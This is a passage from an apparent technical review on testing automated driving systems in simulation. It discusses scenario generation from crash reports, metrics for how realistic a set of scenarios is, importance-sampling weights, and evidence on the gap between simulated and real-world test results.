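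A tester could use both methods to find out whether the shape of the original road causes a failure, running the crash first at the original site and then on similar roads. The tester would need to keep the actor's speed and timing relative to the ego vehicle the same on each road, or the comparison would mix the effects of the road with those of the path.

### Many versions of one crash

If a crash report doesn't specify a path, a tester can simulate many possible paths instead of picking one. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline* does this with Scenic, a programming language in which a scenario can contain ranges in place of fixed values. A language model, GPT-4o mini, fills in a form from the crash summary and sketch, then checks its entries against the evidence. In 50 cases, its entries matched those made by people 100% of the time for the environment and the road, 98% for the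 broken traffic rules, and 97% for the actors.

The program then picks one of four road templates (straight road, curve, crossroads or T-junction), each of which uses a map that comes with CARLA. It creates 2,000 versions of each scenario by varying details such as speeds and starting distances. Two assessors compared 20 of these versions with the original reports. For two of the scenarios, over 80% of their ratings were "match", the highest of four levels.

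Two thousand versions can still miss the real crash if the ranges are wrong. When a report contains no speed, as in the Volkswagen crash, the program uses 10 m/s and can vary it between 8 and 12 m/s. If the Chevrolet was really travelling at 20 m/s and drifting at 6°, the Volkswagen had 0.8 seconds to respond. At 10 m/s and the same angle, it would have 1.7 seconds. An ADS with a one-second reaction time could then start braking before the impact in the simulation, but not on the real road. To set ranges that cover what could have happened, the tester needs the speeds of real drivers on similar roads.

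The pipeline's test results are also harder to interpret than its reading accuracy. The researchers ran six scenarios with the ADS Autoware, and in four of them the program and both assessors counted the same number of traffic violations. This agreement supports the program's counts, but it doesn't show that Autoware drove badly. In one scenario, based on a crash caused by brake failure, the script forces a vehicle into the junction. An ADS can't stop at a stop sign if the test has disabled its brakes, so the tester has to know which vehicle the script controls before attributing the violation.

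### Starting from crashes of automated vehicles

Some human drivers' crashes have causes that don't apply to ADSs, such as falling asleep, so some researchers start from crashes that involved automated vehicles. *Txt2Sce* (Ji, Feng and colleagues, 2025) collected 387 California crash reports from 2019 to April 2024. A keyword search removed rear-end crashes, which left 180. Grouping similar crashes and dropping the simplest then produced 33 starting scenarios. All 33 ran in CARLA, and 31 matched their reports. In the other two, the actors moved at the wrong time.

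The program then adds elements such as rain, a second car or an obstacle to each scenario, one at a time, and varies their properties. The scenarios form a tree in which each differs from the one above it by a single added element. If Autoware drives normally in one scenario but stops once a bicycle crossing the road is added, the bicycle probably triggered the stop.

The program generated 4,373 scenarios from the 33 starting points. The team removed near-duplicates and ran the remaining 1,832. Autoware behaved unexpectedly 1,788 times. Most of these cases (1,143) were jerky or otherwise uncomfortable driving, and only 179 were collisions. The actors' default speeds are low, at 6 m/s for a car and 3 m/s for a bicycle.

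Ji and colleagues traced some of the failures to Autoware's code, which is strong evidence that the tests are useful. But all three defects they describe in detail prevent the vehicle from setting off. In one, the control software starts before it receives the destination and then waits forever. In another, Autoware combines strong acceleration with sharp steering on a wet road, and the front wheels slip. These defects are worth finding, but they have little to do with the crashes in the reports. The reports mainly gave the team a varied set of situations to search for faults.

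In *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, Parashar and Fan (2026) used federal records of crashes involving automated vehicles. They began with 2,295 records, of which 1,911 contained a readable description. They then kept only crashes in which both vehicles were going straight, turning left or turning right, because the simulator MetaDrive can easily reproduce these movements. That left 235 crashes, about a tenth of the original records.

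Parashar and Fan sorted 235 crashes by road type, what each vehicle was doing and whether there were roadworks. Only 14 of the 25 possible combinations occurred, and in 104 of the crashes two vehicles were going straight at an intersection without roadworks. To avoid testing that situation repeatedly, the researchers grouped the crashes into 20 clusters and made one scenario from each. Seventeen of the 20 scenarios fully matched the intended combination.

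Much of what happens in these scenarios comes from a language model, GPT-5.2, which first rewrites each crash description so that the simulator can stage it. It may add an actor that speeds up and then brakes suddenly, because the researchers had written a program for that movement. For one cluster, the records contained no useful information about the crash, so the model invented a crash. A further step changes starting distances and speeds to bring the vehicles closer together. This reduced the smallest gap in 14 of the 16 scenarios that had not already ended in a collision.

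The vehicle under test followed the IDM, the car-following formula from an earlier section, so the results don't describe a complete ADS. It often hit traffic cones at roadworks, although only 9 of the 235 crashes involved that situation. A tester who copied only the most common crashes would probably have missed this weakness.

### How much the invented paths matter

*The Case for Negative Data* (2025) says it is unclear whether simulations made from crash reports are realistic enough to support a safety claim. It therefore gives the reports directly to a language model that monitors driving.

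The criticism matters less when the aim is to find faults. If the ego vehicle hits a car that a careful driver would have avoided, the developer has found a fault, even if the real car took a different path. The simulated path only has to be possible. Developers can use a reference driver, like the one Xiao and colleagues used, to judge whether a careful driver would have avoided the collision. A tester who wants to know how many real crashes an ADS would prevent does need the original path, because a difference of half a second can determine whether a crash counts as preventable.

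Video can supply much of the movement missing from crash reports. *How would autonomous vehicles behave in real world crash scenarios* describes how researchers reconstructed 453 crashes in China from high-definition recordings of the lead-up to each one. They replaced each of the 596 cars involved with Apollo, one at a time, and Apollo avoided the crash in 363 cases, or 61%. The cars' paths come from measurements, but the sample can include only crashes that a camera recorded.

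Another remedy is to model drivers better. CrashSim, from *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026), imitates how people brake before an impact. SoVAR can't do this because it keeps vehicle speeds constant.

### Which crashes reach the records

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the Insurance Institute study from the first section, cites an estimate that more than half of American crashes in 2019 were not reported to the police. Even among crashes with injuries, about a third went unreported. The federal records behind TRACE are narrower still because they cover only fatal crashes, which helps explain why nearly half of TRACE's scenarios are head-on collisions.

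Reports about automated vehicles have the opposite bias, toward minor crashes, because for years companies had to report any physical contact, however slight. Teoh and colleagues read the descriptions of 736 such crashes and judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported only 22% of them to the police. A test set that combines fatal crashes by human drivers and minor bumps by robotaxis therefore doesn't represent either group's driving.

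Even a complete record of crashes wouldn't show how often each situation occurs. In the risk sum from the first section, f(s) is the frequency of a type of situation. If h(s) is the chance that a human driver crashes in it, the rate of recorded crashes is f(s) × h(s). Suppose, with invented numbers, that drivers meet an oncoming car in their lane once per million miles and crash in 10% of cases. They also make 1,000 difficult left turns per million miles and crash in 0.01% of them. Both situations produce 0.1 crashes per million miles, although the left turns are a thousand times more common. An ADS that crashes 1% of the time in either situation would have 0.01 crashes per million miles from oncoming cars and 10 from left turns.

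Crash reports are biased towards severe crashes, so a tester also needs ordinary traffic data to weight the scenarios correctly. This bias can be an advantage for finding faults, because developers most want to prevent severe crashes.

### Human crashes and machine crashes

Human drivers' crashes are also an incomplete guide to the crashes an ADS will have. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's driverless cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. Every two-car rear-end crash has one car in front and one behind, so human drivers as a group are in each position about equally often. For Waymo, the two reductions imply that its cars are rear-ended six to seven times as often as they rear-end another vehicle.

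Alam and colleagues found a similar pattern in California, where the largest group of crashes (27%) involved a vehicle hitting a stopped automated vehicle from behind. Ji and colleagues removed rear-end crashes from their data, and Parashar and Fan chose movements that exclude stopped vehicles. Leaving out crashes that the ADS couldn't have prevented is reasonable, but an ADS may also stop where the driver behind doesn't expect it, and a test set without rear-end crashes can't reveal that problem. The manufacturers attribute 83% of the crashes to the other road user, but they write the reports themselves, so the reports don't establish who was responsible.

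Human crashes remain relevant because an ADS, though it won't fall asleep itself, may meet a human driver who does. Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) treats the driver who creates the danger separately from the driver who has to respond to it. The company reconstructed 72 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, using detailed reports from the local police and the state transport department. It then replaced the human drivers with its own software, one at a time, in 91 simulations.

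In 52 of these, the software replaced the driver who made the first unexpected move, and it avoided every crash. The result is limited evidence of safety, because replacing a driver who ran a red light with software that stops at red lights usually leaves no crash to avoid. Even if the crashes were a representative sample, 52 successes out of 52 would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%, by the formula from the first section.

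The other 39 simulations are more informative, because the software had to respond to someone else's mistake. It avoided the crash in 82% of them and made it less severe in another 10%. In the remaining 8%, another vehicle hit the simulated car from behind, as in the original crash.

A replay of human crashes can't reveal new crashes that the ADS would cause in situations people handle safely. Suppose human drivers crash in 10 of a million left turns, and an ADS would avoid 9 of those 10 crashes. Replaying those 10 crashes would give an estimated reduction of 90%. If the ADS also crashes in 5 of the other 999,990 turns, it has 6 crashes in total, so the true reduction is 40%.

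Waymo's own driving provides some of the missing cases. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes a set of more than 13,000 scenarios for San Francisco and Phoenix, which the company chose mainly by analysing its driving data and systematically identifying relevant situations. To check for gaps, it looked at cases in which a test driver had taken over from the automated system and a simulation without the takeover ended in a collision. The vehicle's sensors had recorded the movements leading up to these cases. Only a developer with a test fleet can collect such cases, and they become rarer as the software improves.

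## How the realism of a set of scenarios is measured

A single scenario is realistic if it could happen on a real road, while a set of scenarios is realistic if each kind of situation makes up about the same share of the set as of real traffic. Every turn in the left-turn test set from the first section could be plausible, but the set would still be unrealistic because 50% of its gaps were tight instead of 2%.

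Researchers have judged the realism of DeepScenario, a public collection of simulated drives, in two ways. *Reality Bites* (2024), a study of how well language models judge realism, used 64 of its scenarios as examples of realistic driving. *Synthetic vs. Real* (Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi, 2025) compared the collection's collisions with real ones and found very different proportions.

Developers need to know about both kinds of realism. Many practitioners interviewed for *Industry Practices for Challenging Autonomous Driving Systems with Critical Scenarios* (2023) had trouble assessing dangerous scenarios. They lacked criteria for realism, and some stressed that they needed to know how likely such scenarios are in real traffic. The Sim Agents Challenge score doesn't measure that likelihood, because it compares movements within scenes that Waymo has already picked.

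### Distances between two distributions

To compare a test set with the road, a tester sorts both into the same categories. Let f(s) be the share of real traffic that falls into category s, and g(s) the share of the test set. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV = ½ × Σ |g(s) − f(s)|

The total variation distance is 0 if each category has the same share in both sets and 1 if the sets have no category in common. For the left turns, it is ½ × (0.48 + 0.48) = 0.48, so the tester would have to replace 48% of the test set to get the proportions right. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, explain the distance as an upper limit on how much the total share of any group of conditions can differ between the sets. At 0.05, that difference is at most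 five percentage points.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how much information a scenario's category gives, on average, about which of the two sets the scenario came from, when both sets are equally likely. In bits, it ranges from 0, if the category gives no information about the set, to 1, if it always identifies the set. For the left turns, the divergence is 0.26 and the total variation distance between the same two sets is 0.48, so values of the two measures can't be compared with each other.

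Neither measure takes into account how far apart the categories are. Suppose each metre is its own category and every real gap is 20 metres. A test set in which every gap is 21 metres then gets the worst possible score, and so does one in which every gap is 70 metres. The Wasserstein distance measures how far the values would have to move, on average, to match the real ones, which is 1 metre for the first set and 50 metres for the second. *Scenario Parameter Generation Method and Scenario Representativeness Metric for Scenario-Based Assessment* (2022) uses it to compare generated speeds, distances and similar values with recorded ones.

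These distances need a baseline, because even two samples of the same traffic differ a little. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) provides one by splitting recorded driving into halves. The Wasserstein distance between the halves was 0.15 for acceleration on one platform and 0.10 on the other. When the program turned a vehicle into an attacker, the vehicle's distance from recorded driving rose by 0.89 and 1.08, respectively. These increases are far larger than chance would produce, but an attack isn't typical driving, so a large distance doesn't show that the attack is impossible.

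### Simulated collisions against Californian ones

Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi started with 1,050 simulated collisions from DeepScenario. A program had found them by running Apollo on four roads of a San Francisco map and searching for dangerous situations. The researchers dropped one case in which they saw no clear collision. For comparison, they took 603 reports of real collisions that manufacturers had sent to the Californian authorities by June 2023. They removed reports that were hard to read and those in which a person was driving, which left 282.

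They compared five attributes that they could extract from both sources. The distances below follow from their counts.

| Attribute | Example of the mismatch (simulated against real) | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | Rain: 49% against 5% | 0.44 |
| Road surface | Wet: 49% against 6% | 0.43 |
| Type of collision | Pedestrian hit: 10% against 0.4% | 0.29 |
| Lighting | Dark with street lights: 50% against 33% | 0.17 |
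| Unusual road conditions | None: 100% against 97% | 0.03 |

Chance doesn't explain the larger distances. Two random samples of these sizes from the same population would typically differ by about 0.05 in type of collision.

The weather mismatch arises because DeepScenario has only sunny and rainy weather and uses them about equally. The road surface is wet whenever it rains, so the first two rows largely show the same mismatch. The simulated vehicles hit 106 pedestrians and the Californian vehicles hit one, which is harder to explain. Simulated pedestrians may walk into traffic too readily, or the companies may have tested mostly where few people walk.

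The Californian reports are also a questionable yardstick for weather. San Francisco had rain or other precipitation on about 19% of days in 2023, but only 5% of the reported collisions happened in rain. The companies may have kept their cars off the road in bad weather, though only they know. If the simulation had matched the reports perfectly, it might have reproduced the companies' test schedules as well as the traffic. The two sets also involve different driving software.

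The distance also depends on how we categorize the collisions. If we merge rear-end collisions, sideswipes and broadside collisions into one category, the distance for type of collision falls from 0.29 to 0.10, although the collisions are the same. A low distance computed with coarse categories is therefore weak evidence of realism.

None of the five attributes describes the shape of the road or how the actors moved. "Unusual road conditions" covers problems such as holes and roadworks, and the type of collision mainly records which parts of the vehicles touched. A crash on a 25-metre bend and one on a straight road can therefore have identical entries. The Californian reports also record what each vehicle was doing before the crash, such as changing lanes or parking, but the researchers couldn't get this from DeepScenario because its simulator had lost its online services and each scenario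 file contained only six snapshots over three seconds.

### How the same collisions came out as similar

Song and colleagues also compared individual collisions. They turned each collision into a row of 32 zeros and ones, with a one for each value that applied, such as "rain" or "rear-end", and measured the Euclidean (straight-line) distance between rows. By this measure, they found every simulated collision similar to the real ones.

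The main reason is that they removed duplicates first. The 1,049 simulated collisions contain only 24 different combinations of attributes, and the 282 real ones contain 40. Seventeen of the 24 also occur in the Californian reports, so the comparison treats them as perfect matches, with a distance of zero from the nearest real collision, even when their frequencies differ. Rear-end collisions in clear daylight, for example, make up 38% of the real set and 11% of the simulated one. Rear-end collisions in daytime rain make up 1% of the real set and 10% of the simulated one.

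The threshold for the other seven was loose. The researchers counted a simulated collision as similar if its nearest real neighbour was less than 1.40 away, the largest distance between any real collision and its own nearest real neighbour. Two collisions that differ in one attribute differ in two digits, so they are √2, or about 1.41, apart, though the researchers had condensed the 32 digits to six numbers, which changes the distances somewhat. A simulated collision could therefore differ from every real one in an important attribute and still count as similar. DeepScenario's 61 collisions with pedestrians in the rain counted as similar even though the California data had none, presumably because it had other kinds of collision in the rain.

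The two results are compatible because the Euclidean comparison shows that the scenarios' combinations of weather, light and collision type mostly occur in reality, while the distributions reveal that the scenarios contain them in the wrong proportions.

### CrashSim and the mix of crash types

CrashSim, the generator that imitates braking before an impact, is designed to make both individual crashes and the whole set realistic. According to *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors*, it starts from an ordinary scene in the nuScenes dataset. A model that accepts images and text picks a vehicle that could plausibly cause a crash, based partly on statistics for how common each crash type is. The program then finds a similar real crash or near miss and uses the vehicle movements from that event to guide the new crash.

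The drivers' emergency response accounts for 32% of the sequence in real crashes, 22% in CrashSim's crashes, and 12% in CrashSim's crashes without the lookup. In crashes from two other generators, LD-scene and Strive, the attacking vehicles mostly kept accelerating towards the ego vehicle, which few real drivers do.

The researchers compared the mix of crash types in the whole set with US crash statistics. Over five broad categories, the total variation distance was 0.093, which means about 9% of the set's crashes would have to change category to match the US shares. Over sixteen finer categories, the Jensen-Shannon divergence was 0.078. Both alternatives were further from the US mix on both measures.

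However, CrashSim had an advantage because its model received real crash-type statistics as guidance. Without that model, the two distances rose to 0.281 and 0.185. The model also interprets the scene, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the statistics. Even with the statistics, lane-change crashes remained too common, because many nuScenes scenes contain cars in neighbouring lanes.

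The match may also change once an ADS is driving. When the researchers built their test set of more than 4,000 crashes and near misses, the ego vehicle followed its recorded path. In the tests, a planner drives the vehicle. If it brakes earlier, it may avoid the rear-end crashes but not those at junctions. The distance was measured on the crashes in the test set, so it doesn't describe the crashes that a particular planner will have.

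Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, tried to reproduce how often crashes happen at a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Their simulated traffic had 1.25 crashes per 10,000 kilometres, compared with 1.21 in reality. When their program predicts a conflict between vehicles, it either corrects the movement or lets the conflict happen, and the team tuned the chance of letting it happen to fit real crash statistics. The agreement on the crash rate therefore mainly shows that the tuning worked. The simulation also reproduced the distances between vehicles in near misses, which is better evidence of realism unless the team tuned for those too.

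### Testing danger more often than it occurs

Few testers would want a distance of zero, because a set that matched the road exactly would consist almost entirely of uneventful driving.

Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*, measured the trade-off between matching real driving and covering rare situations. They chose 118 test cases from about 56,000 recorded stretches of driving, each 15 seconds long. A random choice matched the recordings more closely than their method did, but it missed most of the unusual situations. With their method, 77 of the 118 cases came from the most unusual 1% of the recordings. They then weighted the cases so that together they represent ordinary driving again.

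In the first section, weighting each left turn by f(s)/g(s) gave the correct road figures. For n runs drawn from any test set, the same weights give:

estimated crash rate = (1/n) × Σ f(s)/g(s), added up over all runs that end in a crash.

This corrects the proportions on average because g(s) cancels out. If scenario s ends in a crash with probability q(s), it contributes g(s) × q(s) × f(s)/g(s) = f(s) × q(s) to the estimated crash rate. Statisticians call the method importance sampling. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (Zhao, Lam and colleagues, 2016) applied it to cars that cut in, and needed roughly 2,000 to 20,000 times less driving than with natural traffic.

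*Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to continuous highway traffic. Its simulated drivers normally behave as recorded drivers did. At critical moments, the program makes a dangerous movement by one vehicle more likely and records by how much. If real drivers would cut in at that moment once in 10,000 times and the simulated driver does so half the time, a run with the cut-in gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. Each further altered movement multiplies the weight by another such ratio. With many alterations, the weights would vary so much that a few runs would determine the result, so the program changes less than 2% of the movements near the ego vehicle.

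In the altered traffic, one of their two test vehicles had 0.046 crashes per 400-metre run, or about one every five miles. In unaltered simulated traffic, it crashed about once every 1.5 million miles. The weighted results matched those from unaltered traffic for all five types of crash, within the precision of the experiment, and took about 23,000 runs instead of 141 million. However, the weights restore only the proportions of the simulated traffic, which the team built from recordings made on dry highways in daylight.

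Weights can also reverse the conclusion drawn from a test. In an example by Qian and colleagues, a system fails 5 of the 118 cases. Its estimated crash rate is about 14 times that of human drivers if those 5 are everyday situations, but far below the human rate if they are very rare ones, such as a bumpy road with few vehicles nearby.

Even 14 looks much too low. Three of the everyday cases that the system fails have weights above 0.02 each. If the weights are shares of driving, the system fails in more than 6% of all 15-second stretches and would crash about every four minutes. The formula scales down every failure, even those in ordinary driving, to compensate for the extra crashes in the pool. The figure isn't a usable crash rate, but the example still shows that counting failures without weights can mislead.

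### When the weights are unknown

A tester can calculate g for a program that draws scenarios at random with set probabilities. A search like the one in LawBreaker has no set probabilities, because each new scenario depends on the results of earlier ones. The tester can count the scenarios of each type that the search produces, but within each type the search still favours the most dangerous versions.

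The real frequency f has to come from observation. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) labels recorded driving with tags such as "braking" and "leading vehicle", searches for the combination that defines a scenario and counts how often it occurs per hour. This works for common situations. For rare ones, the tester may have only a range, as in this example with invented numbers for left turns:

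| What the oncoming driver does | Encounters per million miles | Chance of a crash | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps a steady speed | 2,000 | 0.01% | 0.2 |
| Speeds up to close the gap | 20 | 1% | 0.2 |
| Drives without headlights at night | 0.1 to 10 | 20% | 0.02 to 2 |

The total lies between 0.42 and 2.4 crashes per million miles. If the limit is 1, the tester can't say whether the ADS meets it, and more simulation won't help because the uncertainty is about how often unlit cars appear on real roads. But the tester can calculate that the ADS stays within the limit as long as it encounters no more than three unlit cars per million miles. Finding out whether the rate is above three is easier than measuring it exactly.

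Such wide ranges are realistic. *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (2024) compared US crash records with recordings of everyday driving and found a crash rate about ten times as high in the recordings as in the records of non-fatal crashes. The sources count different things, so both figures may be correct, but testers get very different results depending on which source they take weights from. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues include this uncertainty in the distance. They combine the counts from the road with a range of prior assumptions and report the lowest and highest resulting distances. So far they have demonstrated this only on a simplified example with 32 categories.

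Weighting also becomes unreliable when the test set contains too few ordinary runs. Suppose 98% of real left turns are ordinary, but only 10 of 1,000 test runs are. Each of those 10 runs then counts 98 times, so a single crash among them raises the estimated crash rate by almost ten percentage points. *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity* (2024) warns that the estimate may not converge to an accurate value when the number of tests is strictly limited.

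### When a frequency is zero

If a situation occurs on the road but never in the test set, g is zero and there is no test run to weight. *Adaptive Testing for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) states that an estimate is valid only if g is above zero wherever a real crash is possible. DeepScenario doesn't meet this condition because it has no cyclists.

If a scenario in the test set can't happen on the road, f is zero and so is the scenario's weight, which correctly removes a false alarm from the estimate. But a situation missing from the records may just be rare. None of the 282 Californian collisions involved a pedestrian in the rain, but by the formula from the first section, such collisions could still make up as much as 1.1% of the total. A tester who took their absence as proof that they can't happen would throw out 61 of DeepScenario's collisions.

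## Whether a simulated result holds on the road

Weighting corrects how much each scenario counts, but the crash chance in each scenario, q(s), still comes from the simulator. On the road the chance is p(s), and the two can differ even if the tester has copied the road exactly and every actor moves as a real driver would. The simulator also has to imitate the ego vehicle's sensors, brakes, tyres and computer, and an error in imitating any of them can turn a failure into a pass or the reverse.

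The hedge on the bend shows how small such errors can be. At 10 m/s on the 50-metre bend, the ego vehicle had 26.5 metres in which to stop for the pedestrian and needed 20. Suppose this was the result in simulation, and the real car differs from the simulated one in three ways:

| Difference in the real car (invented numbers) | Extra stopping distance |
|---|---|
| The camera system needs 0.4 seconds longer to recognise a pedestrian in the shadow of the hedge | 4.0 m |
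| The car's computer takes 0.2 seconds longer to run the software | 2.0 m |
| The brakes manage 4.5 m/s² instead of 5 m/s² | 1.1 m |
| All three | 7.1 m |

Any two of these errors leave the result unchanged. With all three, the car needs 27.1 metres to stop and hits the pedestrian at a little over 2 m/s. If the pedestrian had come into view 40 metres ahead, the car would have stopped in time even with all three errors. The accuracy a simulator needs therefore depends on how close the run came to failing.

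Simulators can also give different results when a tester runs the same scenario twice, as happened in 5 to 6% of AETHER's repeated episodes. If a scenario ends in a collision in 20% of runs, a tester who runs it once has an 80% chance of missing the collision. Ten runs cut that chance to 11%. Repetition doesn't help against a wrong brake model, though, because every run contains the same error.

### One car in four settings

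Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran the same driving software with different parts of the test simulated. They used a small model car with a camera and a depth sensor, on indoor tracks a few metres across. The four settings were:

- pure simulation, in which a computer simulates the car, its sensors and the track
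- vehicle-in-the-loop, in which the real car drives but the software receives simulated sensor data for the car's current position
- mixed reality, in which the car uses its real sensors and a program inserts simulated obstacles into their data
- the real world, with a real car, real sensors and real obstacles

One driving program was an end-to-end network that steered from camera images and had learned from 50 laps of real driving in the first of two rooms. The other was a modular program that located obstacles with the depth sensor and planned a path around them. Each track had two stationary obstacles. In the easy layout, both stood on straight stretches. In the hard layout, one stood on a bend and the other just after it. A third layout used a track in the second room. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

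| Software and layout | Pure simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality | Real world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy | 0 of 5 failed | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, hard | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, second room | 0 of 3 | Not run | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
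| Modular, second room | 0 of 3 | Not run | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Pure simulation matched reality only where nothing failed. None of its five failures happened in the real world, and it missed all seven real-world failures. On the hard layout, the end-to-end program failed only in simulation, while in the second room it failed only in reality. A tester therefore couldn't have corrected the results by assuming the simulator was generally too strict or too lenient.

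The camera images probably explain both errors. The network had learned from photographs of the first room, and the simulated images looked quite different. On a similarity index where 1 means identical, simulated images scored 0.21 against real ones, while mixed-reality images scored 0.93. The higher score is to be expected, since most of each mixed-reality image is a real photograph. In the second room, the real background was new to the network, and the simulator didn't reproduce the change well enough to impair the network's performance.

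The researchers could test the cause directly for the modular program by giving its planner the exact positions of the obstacles and repeating the hard layout. All eight real runs then succeeded, as did all eight simulated ones, so the four failures in the earlier real runs came from perception. A test that supplies ready-made object positions, as LawBreaker's did, would have missed all four failures.

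The simulated car also moved differently from the real one. Given the same steering commands, it turned left with a radius 0.81 metres smaller than the real car's 1.79 metres. The error for right turns was only 0.16 metres, and the researchers suspect that the model had been calibrated on right turns. The vehicle-in-the-loop setting removes this error because it uses a real car. The end-to-end program still failed all five runs on the hard layout in that setting, so in this case the sensor data mattered more than the car's movement.

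The table covers only 110 of the study's 311 runs. The others measured movement and sensor data or used exact obstacle positions. With so few runs per layout, some of the differences could be due to chance. If the modular program had the same failure rate in both settings, a split as uneven as 0 and 4 failures in eight runs each would turn up about 8% of the time. On the same assumption, a split as uneven as the end-to-end program's on the hard layout would turn up less than 1% of the time.

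Lambertenghi and colleagues also point out that the small car, simple tracks and basic graphics may have made the gap larger than it would be with a full-size vehicle and an industrial simulator. The tests also had no moving actors. The experiment shows which errors can happen, but a robotaxi developer can't use it to estimate how common they are. Mixed reality was the closest substitute for the real world, but it needs a physical car and runs in real time, so developers couldn't use it to test 30,000 left turns.

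### How often researchers check against real vehicles

Comparisons of this kind are uncommon. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the difference between simulation and reality:

| What the studies did | Number of 235 |
|---|---|
| Tried to reduce the difference | 179 |
| Compared simulation directly with reality in some form | 132 |
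| Used a reference in which scene, sensing and control were all real | 55 |
| Did so with a physical vehicle or hardware experiment | 50 |
| Measured safety outcomes, such as collisions | 34 |
| Reported pass/fail or disengagement rates | 8 |

About a fifth of the studies had a fully real reference that involved physical equipment. Not every study needed one. Recordings can be used to check whether a simulated lidar produces the right points, but a claim about how the ADS drives needs a closed-loop comparison. The survey covers only peer-reviewed work, so the count leaves out unpublished company tests.

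The last row matters most to someone reading a test result. A more realistic image may not change how the ADS drives, and a change in driving may not change whether it passes. But a tiny timing error can change the result when the car is close to the point where it must brake. To find out which errors matter, researchers would have to trace their effects from the sensor data through the driving to the test result. Only three studies measured sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes together, and even measuring all four doesn't prove that one caused the next.

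Fifty studies looked at the realism of traffic, but only 11 looked at the realism of the road or its surroundings. Testers therefore have little research to consult on whether a flattened hill or a misplaced lane line changes a test's verdict.

### What practitioners trust simulation to show

*In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine people who develop or test ADSs, each at a different company, in six countries. The researchers found seven of them through existing contacts, so the interviews show how some experienced people work but don't establish what the industry as a whole believes.

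The interviewees judged that a simulator could be good enough for testing planning or control and still be unsuitable for testing perception, sensor effects or hardware timing. Lighting, shadows and reflections were hard to reproduce. One engineer had also seen models behave differently after conversion to run on the car's more limited computer. Most of the companies therefore combine simulation with tests of the real hardware, then of the whole vehicle on a proving ground, and finally of the vehicle on public roads.

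The model-car experiment supports their distinction. With exact obstacle positions, the simulated and real tests gave the same verdicts even though the simulated car steered inaccurately, presumably because the planner kept correcting its path. But the obstacles in that experiment stood still. The nuPlan-R results showed that a simulator for testing planning in traffic needs other road users that behave realistically as well as realistic braking.

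None of the interviewees had an established method for deciding when a set of scenarios is complete or realistic enough. One warned that dangerous scenarios produced by optimisers or generative AI can stop resembling real driving. Two said they relied partly on experience when it was unclear whether testing was sufficient.

### A familiar route with an unfamiliar situation

A driving system that passes in one simulated situation may fail in another in the same simulator. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) contains 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA. Both routes in a pair have the same location, road shape and traffic conditions, but one contains a standard CARLA situation and the other a variation on it, such as an animal crossing instead of a pedestrian. A difference in results therefore comes from the new situation.

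They tested seven learned driving programs. The table shows how often each completed its routes successfully:

| Program | Familiar situations | Unfamiliar situations |
|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% |
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% |
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% |

The success rates fell by an average of 22.8% relative to their original values. A developer choosing by results on the familiar routes would pick PlanT 2.0, but TransFuser++ did best on the unfamiliar ones.

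The simulator gives PlanT 2.0 the exact positions of objects, so poor perception can't explain its mistakes. When the researchers removed the traffic cones from a construction site but left the large warning sign blocking the lane, the software's score dropped from 100 to 0. It had apparently learned to go round cones rather than whatever blocks the lane. Planning tests in a familiar simulator would have hidden this, so practitioners can trust such tests most when the situations are new to the software.

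For the four strongest programs, a score combining success and driving quality fell by about 54% when they had to behave in an unfamiliar way, such as stopping at a completely blocked road, but by only about 7% when they had to brake for something that looked different.

Some of the situations are far-fetched, including a crocodile on the road and a wall with a photograph of a road printed on it. A rule-based program with full information completed 95.3% of the unfamiliar routes, which shows that nearly all of them were manageable, although the researchers had extended the program to handle these situations. Most of the situations are very rare on real streets, so the average drop of 22.8% is not an estimate of what would happen there. The drop does show that passing a test on practised situations can be a poor guide to performance in new ones.

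Gerstenecker and colleagues argue that robustness in CARLA is necessary but not sufficient for robustness on the road. They are clearly right that it is not sufficient. Robustness in CARLA is a reasonable goal for developers, but a single failed result in simulation does not prove that a program will fail in reality. The end-to-end program on the model car, for example, failed every simulated run on the hard layout and passed every real one.

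### What regulators ask for

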